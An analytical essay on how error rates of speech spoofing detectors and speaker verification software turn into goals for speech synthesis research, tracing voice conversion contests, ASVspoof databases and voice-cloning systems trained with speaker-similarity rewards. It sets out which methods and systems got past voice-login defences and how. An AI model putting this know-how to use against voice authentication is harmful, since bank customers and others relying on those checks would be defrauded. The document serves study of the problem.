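# When machine learning papers report broken defences as progress: security metrics as capability targets

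## How a measure of a defence becomes a goal for research

A spoofing detector, which papers often call a countermeasure, is software that classifies a recording of speech as human or machine-made. Its builders test it on a mixture of human and synthetic recordings and publish its error rate, which they want to be low. A developer of speech synthesis can run the same detector on the output of a new synthesizer and publish the same metric. This developer wants a high error rate, because machine speech that the detector classified as human was presumably realistic.

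Papers on image generation report how often a picture passes a detector of AI-made images. Papers on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, report an attack success rate, the share of attempts on which the attack achieves its goal. Both numbers are security metrics, meaning they measure how well a defence works or how often it fails. A capability target is a number that researchers compete to improve, or train a system to improve, as a sign of progress. The same number can reasonably be treated as both, so a research field may count a result as progress when the people behind the defence would count it as a loss.

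*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2019 fraud in which an AI imitation of a chief executive's voice cost a British energy company $243,000. Human hearing offers little protection. In one experiment the survey describes, listeners heard clones from a commercial system and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

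### The equal error rate

Voice security relies on two kinds of software. Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, as when a bank lets customers log in by voice. The customer first records a sample. The software converts that sample and every later recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and compares the lists. A spoofing detector looks for traces of synthesis in a recording, regardless of whose voice it is. A bank has reason to run both, because a good clone can match the customer's voice and still contain those traces.

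Either program gives each recording a score and passes it if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine recordings that score below the threshold, and the false acceptance rate is the share of false recordings that score at or above it. Raising the threshold increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances. The equal error rate, or EER, is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

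Suppose a detector scores recordings from 0 to 10, giving higher scores to speech that seems more human. Its builders test it on 100 human recordings and 100 recordings from synthesizer A. A year later, another laboratory tests it on the same human recordings and 100 recordings from a newer synthesizer, B.

| Threshold | Human recordings rejected | A's recordings accepted | B's recordings accepted |
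|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 85 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 7 | 35 | 3 | 35 |

Against synthesizer A, the detector's two error rates are equal at a threshold of 5, giving an equal error rate (EER) of 10%. Against synthesizer B, the same detector's error rates are equal at a threshold of 7, and the EER is 35%. At an EER of 50%, the detector does no better than chance. The EER depends on both the detector and the fakes, so people who build detectors and people who build synthesizers can both use it to measure their own work.

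The EER can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Researchers calculate it by resetting the threshold for each new batch of fakes, but a bank sets a threshold and leaves it there. A bank that chose a threshold of 5 when A was the best synthesizer would accept 60 of B's 100 recordings, whereas a results table would show an EER of 35%.

### From measurement to training

A security metric can become a capability target in three steps:

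1. **Measurement.** A number measures a defence. Builders of a detector publish its error rate so that users know how far to trust it.
2. **Reporting.** Papers on the other side present the number as quality. Organisers of voice conversion contests, for instance, have scored entries by how badly a detector did on them.
3. **Training.** Developers train systems to raise the number.

When a number is only reported in a table, a researcher has to read it, guess at an improvement and try it out. Once the number is used in training, a computer does this work itself, many thousands of times, making whatever changes improve the number.

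One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which a system produces an output, receives a score for it, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is the reward. Suppose a speech generator with adjustable settings *θ* produces a recording *x* with probability *p*(*x*; *θ*), and a program assigns that recording a reward *R*(*x*). Training searches for the settings that make the average reward as large as possible:

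maximise over *θ*: E[*R*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *p*(*x*; *θ*)

The generator might produce eight versions of a sentence. The scoring program gives each one a score, *R*, and the update makes the higher-scoring versions more probable. Realism and listeners' preferences affect the update only through *R*. If *R* is a spoofing detector's score for "human", the developer is training the generator to make that detector fail.

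An older technique builds a detector into the training from the start. Developers of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, train two neural networks against each other. The generator, *G*, turns random noise *z* into a sample *G*(*z*), such as a picture or a stretch of speech. The discriminator, *D*, receives real and generated samples and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a sample is real. Training alternates between them. First the discriminator adjusts to separate real samples from generated ones. Then the generator adjusts in whichever direction raises the discriminator's estimate for its own samples. The discriminator catches up, the generator moves again, and the pair repeats this until the developers stop. In its standard form the contest has one objective, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

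min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

Passing a detector can look like the natural measure of realism because of the mathematics of this game. If real samples occur with probability *p*(*x*) and generated ones with probability *q*(*x*), the best possible discriminator outputs *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)). When the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the two probabilities are equal and the output is one half for every sample. Even an ideal detector then performs at chance, with an EER of 50%. Speech researchers have used adversarial training widely. The systems trained this way that Sun and colleagues describe include VITS, from 2021, and StyleTTS 2, from 2023, whose speech earned near-natural ratings.

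Perfectly realistic synthetic speech would defeat every detector, but speech that defeats one detector is not necessarily realistic. The detector may be weak, may have been trained only on older synthesizers, or may respond to a single flaw that the generator has learned to suppress while listeners can still hear others. A GAN's discriminator also protects nobody, and developers usually discard it after training. A spoofing detector on a bank's telephone line can be the same kind of network, but customers depend on it. GAN research began with training generators to fool a private detector, so researchers who know the technique probably see reporting a public detector's error rate as a small step.

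### Why results tables have such pull

Most machine learning research relies on shared scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks a predictive benchmark into four components: a learning problem, a standard split of the data into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Evaluations of detectors often include most of these components. A synthesis researcher who wants to grade new speech can therefore reuse the recordings, metric and list of earlier results that security researchers have assembled.

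Shared scores took hold because they solved a coordination problem. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) reports that government funders brought benchmarking into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when confidence in the field collapsed, so that they could see what their grants were producing. A single agreed measure let researchers settle quickly whose method was better and rely less on slower forms of judgement such as peer review and theory.

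Speed and low cost matter as much as agreement in making a measure a research goal. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) describes the classic case, in which speech recognition researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing every hour once they could score themselves automatically. The book calls the result hill climbing, a long series of small changes, each kept if it raises the score. In speech generation, the alternative to automatic scoring is a panel of listeners. In their survey of voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another's, Sun and colleagues call listening tests the gold standard but also costly. Researchers therefore supplement them with automatic measures, including the error rates of speaker verification software, which indicate how well the target's identity has carried over. They use this security tool to save money, for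 reasons unrelated to fraud. The survey's table of sixteen representative voice conversion systems lists equal error rate (EER) as an evaluation metric for three of them.

Reviewers also add pressure. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the state of the art, the best result so far. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such expectation, and those in systems and privacy said that their fields judge work by theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs. Eight people recruited through one university department and its contacts cannot represent whole disciplines. Still, the contrast may matter for security metrics, because a community that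 wants rankings can adopt an error rate from one that wants guarantees.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, measured how common the language of rankings is by searching the abstracts of accepted papers at six large AI conferences for "state-of-the-art" and its variants. In 2025 the phrase appeared in 41% of abstracts at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and in 20% at ACL, the main language processing conference, down from 53% and 33% in 2021. Across all six conferences, the number of papers using the phrase doubled, from 2,863 in 2021 to 5,974 in 2025, although the share of papers using it fell somewhat. The search cannot distinguish authors who claim a record from those who mention someone else's, so these figures are a rough guide to rivalry.

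Many of the leads behind such claims are slight. Oh compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards, using up to twenty models from each. A lead counted as fragile if it failed any of three lenient tests: the leader had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, its advantage had to be more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, and the ranking had to survive the removal of a fifth of the datasets. Between 39% and 75% of leads were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. On the speech recognition leaderboard, the top two models' word error rates differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers plainly work hard for margins of this size, and they would do the same for a detector's error rate if reviewers checked that number.

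### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and a number that measures harm

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart and the American psychologist Donald Campbell each described the problem with using a measure as a goal. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Campbell's law holds that the more an institution relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. Researchers know this problem from experience. Seven of the eight people whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed recognised that developers can game fixed benchmarks, but all eight still used leaderboards as a rough guide.

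Goodhart's law and Campbell's law point to different kinds of damage from a security metric. Goodhart's law predicts that developers will tune a synthesizer to one detector until the EER approaches 50%, while the speech sounds no better than before. The EER then no longer measures realism, and the paper's readers are misled. Campbell's law points to damage to the defence, which is greatest when the metric remains accurate. An inflated score on a translation benchmark does little harm beyond giving a false picture of translation, but a true rise in a spoofing detector's error rate means that more fakes get past it. Better benchmarks, the usual remedy for gaming, would not prevent this and could make the attack more effective.

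### What studies of benchmark culture have found

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied what machine learning papers treat as success. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. In more than 3,500 sentences, they marked by hand each quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. One paper discussed possible negative effects, and another only mentioned them. The other 98 included papers on face-swapping and video synthesis, none of which referred to deepfakes or misleading video.

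Birhane and colleagues observed that authors used general words such as "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for accuracy or performance. In a paper written that way, a better result on whatever metric the author uses for performance counts as progress, and an author who chooses a detector's error rate need not defend the choice. The study is limited to famous papers rather than typical ones, and it stops in 2019. Its annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, but closely on which values were most common overall.

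Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers, to study which datasets researchers tested on in 133 research tasks between 2015 and 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the available datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median reached 0.60 by 2020, close to the income figure they give for South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113 over the period, with a weaker trend in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

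The same study found that in more than half of the computer vision communities, researchers took at least 71.9% of the datasets they used from another task. Image generation was an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers evaluated on data created for that task. Such borrowing is mostly harmless and often sensible. But it makes the second step look ordinary, because researchers who routinely evaluate their work with tools from other areas would need a special reason not to use a security tool.

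Whether benchmarks decide what researchers work on is a harder question, and Koch and colleagues left the evidence for it out of their study. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analysis to trace AI's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models back to benchmarking. They credited that concentration with remarkable achievements but blamed it for slow progress on explainability, ethical harms and energy use. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, likewise argued that chasing record scores crowds out more promising work, such as collaboration across disciplines. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the case against benchmarks but treats their success in driving progress as undeniable, with the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet as the main example. The critics and the defender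 largely agree that benchmarks influence the direction of research, but disagree about whether that direction has been good.

### What would count as steering

Evidence that metrics influence research in general does not show that a particular security metric has done so. Developers may supply natural speech because customers want it, and detectors then fail more often as a by-product. In that case the metric only records the work. If developers instead set out to raise the detector's error rate because papers earn credit for it, and build things that no customer asked for, the metric has influenced what they do. Both histories can produce the same results table.

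The best evidence that a defence's metric has become a research goal comes from changes that affect the metric but do nothing for customers. Suppose a detector identifies synthetic speech by a faint regularity that no human can hear. Removing it does not improve an audiobook or a satellite navigation voice. If developers remove it anyway, and their paper presents the detector's higher error rate as the benefit, consumer demand is a poor explanation for the work. An improvement that listeners also notice is much weaker evidence, since the developers might have pursued it regardless of the detector.

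Timing can also help identify the cause. If a contest adopts a detector's score, the next round of entries may contain new components aimed at that score. The rule probably caused the change if comparable groups outside the contest carried on as before. Without those groups for comparison, the new components might only reflect a method that became popular everywhere that year. Interviews can reveal motives, though people may give a tidier reason for choosing a metric than the one they had at the time.

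The most direct evidence that a detector's score became a goal for a particular system is that its developers used the score as a training reward. The score then shaped the system by design, and nobody has to infer the developers' intentions from a results table. To judge whether the same is true of a field, somebody would have to count how many developers train this way and check whether others copy them. If detectors failed at the same growing rate on systems whose developers had never reported the score or trained on it, that would be evidence that the score was not steering research.

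These tests are hardest to apply to voice cloning, because a patient who wants a copy of her voice before she loses it to surgery needs almost the same thing from the software as a fraudster who wants to get through a bank's voice login.

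## Voice conversion contests that scored systems by fooling a detector

In the mid-2010s, speech from neural networks often sounded flat and muffled. Developers trained a network by penalising the difference between its output and a real recording. Such a network learns to stay close to the average of all the ways a person might say something, which loses much of the variation in natural speech. Saito, Takamichi and Saruwatari (2017), in *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis Incorporating Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to restore that variation by making the synthesizer fool a detector during training. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, had two parts:

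loss = generation error + *ω* × adversarial loss

The generation error measures how far the output is from the real recording. The adversarial loss is high when a discriminator, the detecting half of a GAN, classifies the output as synthetic. The weight *ω* sets how much the adversarial loss counts in training. When *ω* is 0, training is conventional, and when it is 1, both losses count equally, after a rescaling that this formula omits. The researchers remarked that their discriminator could be regarded as a spoofing detector, so synthesis researchers could borrow techniques from people who defend voice logins.

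Their synthesizer described speech as sets of numbers, one for every five milliseconds. They also reported a "spoofing rate", the share of those sets that a discriminator classified as natural. For this measurement, they trained the discriminator on human speech and the output of a conventionally trained synthesizer. The rate climbed steeply as *ω* rose from 0 to 0.2, then levelled off, and was above 0.99 at *ω* = 0.3. The generation error increased over the same range.

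In paired comparisons, panels of 22 to 24 listeners preferred speech produced with the new training to speech produced with the old at both weights tested, 0.3 and 1.0. They also slightly preferred 1.0 to 0.3, although the spoofing rate was nearly the same at both weights. All the speech imitated one male Japanese speaker.

In another experiment, Saito and colleagues gave the discriminator inputs from anti-spoofing research, including measures of how the sound changes from moment to moment. These inputs are good at separating human from synthetic speech, but a panel of 31 listeners clearly preferred the speech from the system trained without them.

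The spoofing rate was a weak measure of security because it counted slices of a few milliseconds, while a bank's detector classifies a whole recording, and because the discriminator had been trained only to recognise the old synthesizer. But the researchers used the rate to track their training, for which a private discriminator was enough. The organisers of a voice conversion contest soon applied the same reasoning to a detector designed for security.

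### The 2018 contest

The Voice Conversion Challenge began in 2016. Its organisers give every entrant the same recordings and ask for software that makes one speaker sound like another. In the 2018 edition, entrants converted 35 sentences for each of 16 pairs of speakers. Then 267 paid listeners rated how natural the results sounded, from 1 to 5, and how closely they matched the intended voice.

The organisers of the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge thought listening panels held the field back (Kinnunen, Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues, *A Spoofing Benchmark for the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge*, 2018). Listening tests are expensive, slow and impossible to repeat exactly, so a developer cannot run one after every change to the software. The organisers wanted an automatic score for artifacts, the traces that processing leaves in a recording, and spoofing detectors were already designed to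 find those.

Their detector contained two statistical models, one of human speech and one of artificial speech. It scored each recording by comparing how probable the recording was under each model:

score = log [ *p*(recording | human) / *p*(recording | artificial) ]

A high detector score means that the recording resembles human speech. The organisers ran the detector on all the recordings from one entry, mixed with genuine ones, and calculated the equal error rate (EER). An entry without artifacts would ideally have an EER of 50%, which is chance. The organisers also suggested dividing the EER by ten to get a number roughly like a listener's mark out of five.

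The organisers openly stated that "the viewpoint is now switched from defender to attacker". They held the detector fixed and wanted developers to raise its error rate. They proposed the score as a tool for optimising voice conversion as well as for comparing systems, which amounts to recommending a security metric as a capability target.

The organisers trained the detector on the 2016 entries and tuned it on earlier data, without using any 2018 entries, so that each new system would have "an equal opportunity to break down our countermeasure". This was fair to the entrants, but detectors of this kind perform poorly on unfamiliar material. When Kinnunen and colleagues trained theirs on a 2015 collection of fakes, its EER was below 2% on other recordings from that collection and about 35% on the 2016 contest entries. A high error rate on a 2018 entry could therefore mean that the entry had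 few audible or measurable artefacts, or only that it differed from the detector's training data.

The organisers later found that some human recordings were in both the training and the test data, which had made the detector look too accurate. They issued a corrected version of the paper in September 2019. Its abstract still gives the original finding that every entry scored below 30%, but in the corrected results table, six of the 23 entries exceeded 30% with one set of acoustic features, and two did with another.

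Two entries show that the score measured detectable artifacts rather than the quality of the conversion. Listeners rated N10 the most natural, at about 4.1 out of 5, but its EER with the first set of features was only 4.64%, among the lower scores in the contest. The organisers suspected that N10 stored sound in a coarse numerical format that left traces no listener could hear. D02 had the highest EER, 43.94%. Listeners said its output sounded very much like the original speaker and nothing like the target. It had probably left few artifacts because it had hardly altered the recording.

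An artifact score is not supposed to measure whether the voice has changed, so D02's result is not a mistake. But it shows that the score would be a bad goal on its own, because the surest way to raise it is to convert nothing. Pursuing the score could also mean removing traces that no listener noticed, as N10's developers would have had to do to improve theirs. Across all the entries, the organisers saw no strong association between the EER and the listeners' ratings, yet they took the distance between most entries and 50% as a sign of "plenty of margin for improving the quality of the samples".

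### The 2020 contest

Two years later the organisers added more automatic measures. Das, Kinnunen and colleagues (2020), in *Predictions of Subjective Ratings and Spoofing Assessments of Voice Conversion Challenge 2020*, reported results for 31 systems in Task 1, where both speakers used English, and 28 in Task 2, where the target spoke Finnish, German or Mandarin. The main evaluation was still by ear, with panels of 68 native English and 206 native Japanese listeners. Alongside it, the organisers measured:

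- how often speaker verification accepted the converted voice as the target, and how often it failed to match it with the original speaker;
- the verification software's EER when it had to separate converted speech from the target's own, and a direct comparison of the numerical descriptions of the two voices;
- a spoofing detector's EER;
- the naturalness rating that a neural network predicted listeners would give;
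- the share of words that speech recognition software got wrong.

The results were alarming for anyone who relied on the verification software alone. In Task 1, it accepted more than 90% of the recordings from 20 of the 31 systems as the target speaker, including every recording from five of them. Task 2 was harder, and ten systems passed 90%.

The organisers then correlated each measure with the listeners' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

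| Correlation with English listeners' ratings | Task 1 naturalness | Task 1 similarity | Task 2 naturalness | Task 2 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification EER | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Spoofing detector EER | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The Japanese panel's ratings showed much the same pattern. The detector's error rate, which the organisers had proposed two years earlier as a stand-in for part of the listening test, did not predict either panel's ratings to a statistically significant degree. Das and colleagues had expected a better result, and suggested that the problem was the detector's training data, which lacked many of the ten types of vocoder (the component that generates the sound wave) used in the entries.

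Individual systems show how far copying a voice and fooling a detector can come apart. The organisers identified entrants only by number.

| Task 1 system | Accepted as the target | Not matched with the original speaker | Spoofing detector EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| T10 | 100% | 100% | 43.98% |
| T30 | 99.75% | 100% | 2.02% |
| T14 | 6% | 99.5% | 61.96% |
| T12 | 0% | 8% | 31.46% |

T30 copied the target's voice almost perfectly by the verification software's measure, but the detector picked out its output with an EER of 2%. T14 removed the original speaker's identity without reproducing the target's, yet its detector EER was above 50%, which means the detector tended to rate its output as more human than real recordings. A bank that ran both the verification software and the detector would stop most attacks from either system. T10 would be a much greater threat because it did well against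 both programs. T12 resembles D02 from 2018, because the verification software still recognised the original speaker in 92% of T12's recordings.

A developer who pursued the detector score would therefore have had reason to want a result like T14's, even though the verification software did not match T14's output to the person it was meant to imitate. The verification score is a better guide to what customers want, which makes it a more attractive target.

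In Task 1, listeners judged the output of eight systems to be about as similar to the target as the target's own speech. The listening test could no longer separate these systems, so Das and colleagues compared their verification EERs, which ranged from 37% to 52%. They proposed that the two systems above 50% had slightly exaggerated the target's characteristics. That may be right, but a higher EER at this stage measured success at fooling a machine, since listeners could no longer hear the difference.

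### How the organisers ranked the risk

The organisers published these numbers to show detector builders which conversion methods defeated existing defences, and therefore which fakes to collect and train on. They argued that a detector usually recognises a method's output much more easily after training on it.

They needed one number for the danger from each system, and used the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF. It treats the spoofing detector and the verification software as a single defence and adds up the cost of their errors. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, give it in this form:

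t-DCF = (*C*₀ + *C*₁ × *P*miss + *C*₂ × *P*fa) / (*C*₀ + min(*C*₁, *C*₂))

*P*miss is the share of human speech the detector rejects, and *P*fa is the share of fakes it lets through. *C*₀ is the penalty for errors the verification software makes whatever the detector does. *C*₁ and *C*₂ weight the detector's two kinds of error. The organisers chose the detector threshold that minimised the total. A value of 1 means the detector is no better than one that accepts or rejects everything.

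Das and colleagues read a high value as a sign of a dangerous attack, and listed the five systems with the highest values in each task. But verification software accepted only 0%, 0.5%, 0% and 6% of the recordings from T06, T08, T12 and T14, four of the five systems listed for Task 1. Such systems can score highly because the formula gives the maximum value, 1, when the verification software rejects every fake by itself. A fake that gets past the detector then does no harm, so *C*₂ is zero. The best detector therefore accepts everything, which makes *P*miss zero and the result *C*₀ / *C*₀.

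The organisers noticed this and wrote that against T08 it might have been better to use no detector at all. But they kept the ranking, and recommended that builders of detector databases give priority to several of the methods on their two lists. T10 was missing from the Task 1 list, even though speaker verification accepted it every time and the detector did little better than chance against it. The Task 2 list was more sensible, because four of its five systems, including T10, caused high error rates in both defences.

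### Whether the contest systems reached the detector builders

The organisers' defence can be checked, because detector builders have their own contest series. ASVspoof, first held in 2015, distributes human and fake recordings and compares detectors on them. Tomi Kinnunen and Junichi Yamagishi helped write the official reports on both series, so results from one could easily reach the other. The exchange went both ways, since the detector that scored the 2020 voice conversion entries had been trained on ASVspoof data.

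*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a database of fake speech from 17 synthesis and conversion systems. Three of these systems drew on the 2018 voice conversion contest. Attacks A14 and A15 followed the design of its best system, and A17 used a method "judged to have the highest spoofing capability" there. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) of the verification software and of two basic detectors that the organisers supplied. Against ordinary human impostors, the verification EER was 2.48%.

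| Attack | Speaker verification EER | First detector EER | Second detector EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A14 | 64.01% | 10.85% | 1.22% |
| A15 | 58.85% | 1.26% | 2.22% |
| A17 | 3.92% | 19.62% | 7.71% |

The results followed the same pattern as the contests. The attacks built on the best conversion system defeated speaker verification, but at least one detector easily caught each of them. A17, the attack chosen for its spoofing ability, was hard for the detectors to catch but little better than a human impostor at passing for the target. It was still a useful test for detectors, since only one other attack was harder for the first detector to catch.

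Wang and colleagues deliberately put attacks A14, A15 and A17 only in the evaluation data, because real defenders do not know the next attack in advance. The 2019 contestants therefore could not train on these attacks during the contest, and the rules also forbade them to train on outside speech. Of the 62 teams, the best performers described by Nautsch and colleagues all beat the two basic detectors, often by a wide margin.

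Two attacks in the same database's evaluation data, A16 and A19, provide a small test of whether familiar fakes are easy to catch, because both used methods from the detectors' training data. The first detector had EERs of 0.00% and 0.04% on these attacks, but the second, which was trained on the same fakes as the first, had EERs of 6.31% and 13.94%. Training on a method can help a great deal, but only if the detector uses features in which that method leaves traces.

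Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the organisers made the larger transfer in 2021, when they put all the audio from the 2018 and 2020 voice conversion contests into a new deepfake task. Together with the 2019 attacks, the task covered more than 100 ways of making fakes. The organisers again added the material only to the test and released no new training data. Most of the 33 detectors had done well on a preliminary test drawn from 2019 material, where the best equal error rate was below 1%. The best rate on the full test was 15.63%.

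Liu and colleagues tested detectors on human and fake recordings mixed from different sources, and found that the detectors did poorly on the contest data mainly because of the human recordings, not the fakes. The best detector had an EER of 23.39% when separating the 2018 contest's genuine recordings from all the fakes, but only 0.60% when separating ASVspoof's own genuine recordings from the voice conversion fakes. The contest fakes were easier to detect than the ASVspoof 2019 fakes for the other four leading detectors and the best of the basic ones.

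The detectors had learned too narrow a criterion for genuine speech, apparently based partly on how much silence a recording contained. ASVspoof's genuine recordings had a characteristic share of silence that the contests' genuine recordings did not match. A crude test based on that share alone could separate ASVspoof's human speech from the contest fakes with an EER of about 9%. The 0.60% figure is therefore flattering, because the detector may have relied partly on a cue that would be useless against a fraudster who trimmed his recordings.

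Detectors improved after the contest, with the voice conversion entries as a hard test to work against. In the later work that Liu and colleagues surveyed, the lowest EER on the deepfake task was 2.85%. The builders of the detector that achieved this started from a speech model pre-trained on outside data, which the contest rules had not allowed, and altered their training recordings to make it more robust.

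This supports part of the organisers' defence. Contest systems reached detector builders and exposed a serious weakness that cleaner tests had hidden. Within the contest material, fakes made with neural vocoders were also harder to detect than those made with older methods, which is the kind of guidance the organisers had promised. But the published error rates contributed little to these findings. The 2021 organisers took every entry, whatever its score, and the most revealing recordings were the genuine ones. The same findings would have been possible if nobody had described a detector's failure as a voice conversion system's quality. A17 is the clearest case of a system chosen for its spoofing performance.

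### Whether the score changed what entrants built

The contests took a security metric to the second of the three steps from measurement to training, and the organisers recommended the third. There is little sign that entrants followed that recommendation. Listening tests remained the main evaluation in both years, so entrants had little to gain from tuning their systems to the detector.

In 2018, six of 23 entries had a detector EER above 30%, and in 2020, 18 of the 31 systems in Task 1 did. But the organisers changed the detector, its training data and the human recordings between the two contests. The rise could come from any of these changes, or from the new vocoders that developers adopted to make speech sound better. A fair comparison would run one detector on both sets of entries and look for improvements against it that listeners could not hear.

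Speaker verification was a more promising target because its error rate closely followed listeners' judgements of similarity and could rank systems that listeners could not tell apart. Das and colleagues concluded that large evaluations might come to rely on automatic measures instead of "tedious listening tests". Developers of voice cloning have since come to report a score from the same kind of software as standard, and some have used it as a training reward.

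## Speaker similarity in voice cloning

A voice cloning system takes a recording of a person and a written sentence, and generates speech in which the person seems to read the sentence aloud. Many recent systems are "zero-shot", meaning they need only one short recording and no retraining for each new voice. *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Zheng and Maleki, 2025) describes two standard automatic measures for these systems. To calculate the word error rate, developers transcribe the cloned speech with speech recognition software and count the words that differ from the text. The speaker similarity score, or SIM, uses speaker verification software to measure how closely the clone matches the original voice.

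### How the score works

Computing SIM takes four steps:

1. The developer chooses a speaker verification model, a neural network that other researchers have trained on recordings of many people to tell speakers apart.
2. The model converts the original recording into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 192 of them) that describes the voice.
3. The model converts the clone into an embedding in the same way.
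4. The developer calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, **a** and **b**:

SIM = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the two lists' vector lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the original voice was (3, 4). A clone at (4, 3) would score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A clone at (5, 0) would score 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.60. Papers report the average over a test set, sometimes multiplied by 100.

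A voice login can use the same calculation as SIM to compare a caller with the enrolled customer, then accept the caller if the score is high enough. At a threshold of 0.70, it would accept the clone that scored 0.96 and reject the one that scored 0.60.

The average can hide what the decisions would be. In this invented example, two systems each produce four clones:

| System | Scores of the four clones | Average SIM | Accepted at 0.65 | Accepted at 0.75 |
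|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 | 2 |

A results table would rank P and Q as equals. A bank would find P harmless or devastating, depending on its threshold.

### How SIM became a standard column

VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, was an early zero-shot system that treated speech as a sequence of codes for a language model to predict. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of what later became a common practice, in which developers choose the verification model with the lowest equal error rate (EER) and use it in place of human listeners. The paper also lists VALL-E 2, Seed-TTS and CosyVoice, all from 2024, among the systems whose developers relied on cosine similarity. The Seed-TTS team also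 supplied a set of test sentences and voices, so later developers could use the same test as well as the same metric.

By 2026, developers could compare their systems' scores with those of many others. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Yafeng Chen, Boya Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, reports SIM scores for 17 systems on the Seed-TTS test. On the English sentences, the scores range from 55.0 to 77.2, and the top two systems differ by 0.1 points. JD.com's system scored 73.9, which its developers took as a sign that they had "room to further improve".

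Scores from different papers are not always comparable. IndexTTS-2.5 averages 0.852 on this test, far above its rivals, but its developers used a different verification model. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks that difference in its table and warns against comparing scores across verification models.

Small gains in SIM can be enough for a paper. Zheng and Maleki changed how strongly two existing systems emphasised the reference voice while generating speech, without retraining them. On English sentences from the Seed-TTS test, their preferred setting raised the SIM of one system, F5-TTS, from 0.679 to 0.690, while the word error rate stayed at 1.8%. On Mandarin sentences, SIM rose only from 0.763 to 0.764, and the error rate rose from 1.7% to 1.9%. They judged success by these two measures and ran no listening test, so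 we don't know whether a person could hear the difference. This is a clear case of researchers using a security tool's score as a capability target, although their stated aim was fidelity to the speaker and they had no interest in breaking a login.

### From column to reward

Developers can also train a system to raise SIM. The speech synthesis company Inworld did so, and its *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) credits earlier work, including Seed-TTS, with showing that reinforcement learning improves synthetic speech. In 2026, JD.com used a SIM reward for JoyAI-Voice 2.0, and Cai and colleagues used one for Audio8-TTS. In *SwanVoice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one for a ByteDance system that generates conversations. In *FlexiVoice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded the verification decision itself.

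| System | What the verification model contributed | What else the developers rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| TTS-1 | SIM, with a third of the weight | Word accuracy and predicted sound quality |
| SwanVoice | SIM, with half the weight | Accurate pronunciation |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | SIM, with a sixth of the weight at first and five sixths later | Word accuracy |
| Audio8-TTS | SIM, with 30% of the weight | Word accuracy, and later a score for realism |
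| FlexiVoice | A yes-or-no decision | The emotion the user asked for |

The developers had ordinary reasons for this. Li and colleagues found that a cloned voice could drift away from the original, and they could measure the drift with software from Microsoft's public code for speaker verification. JD.com's developers noticed that the reward for word accuracy began to fluctuate late in training and gave little information about further progress. SIM still gave "finer-grained feedback", so they reversed the weights. Any continuous score has this advantage, because a system that already gets nearly every word right can still gain a hundredth of a point in similarity.

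Cai and colleagues give their reward in full. In their formulas, "clip" means that values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1:

*r*ASR = clip(1 − WER / 2, 0, 1)

*r*SIM = clip(SIM / 0.85, 0, 1)

reward = 0.7 × *r*ASR + 0.3 × *r*SIM

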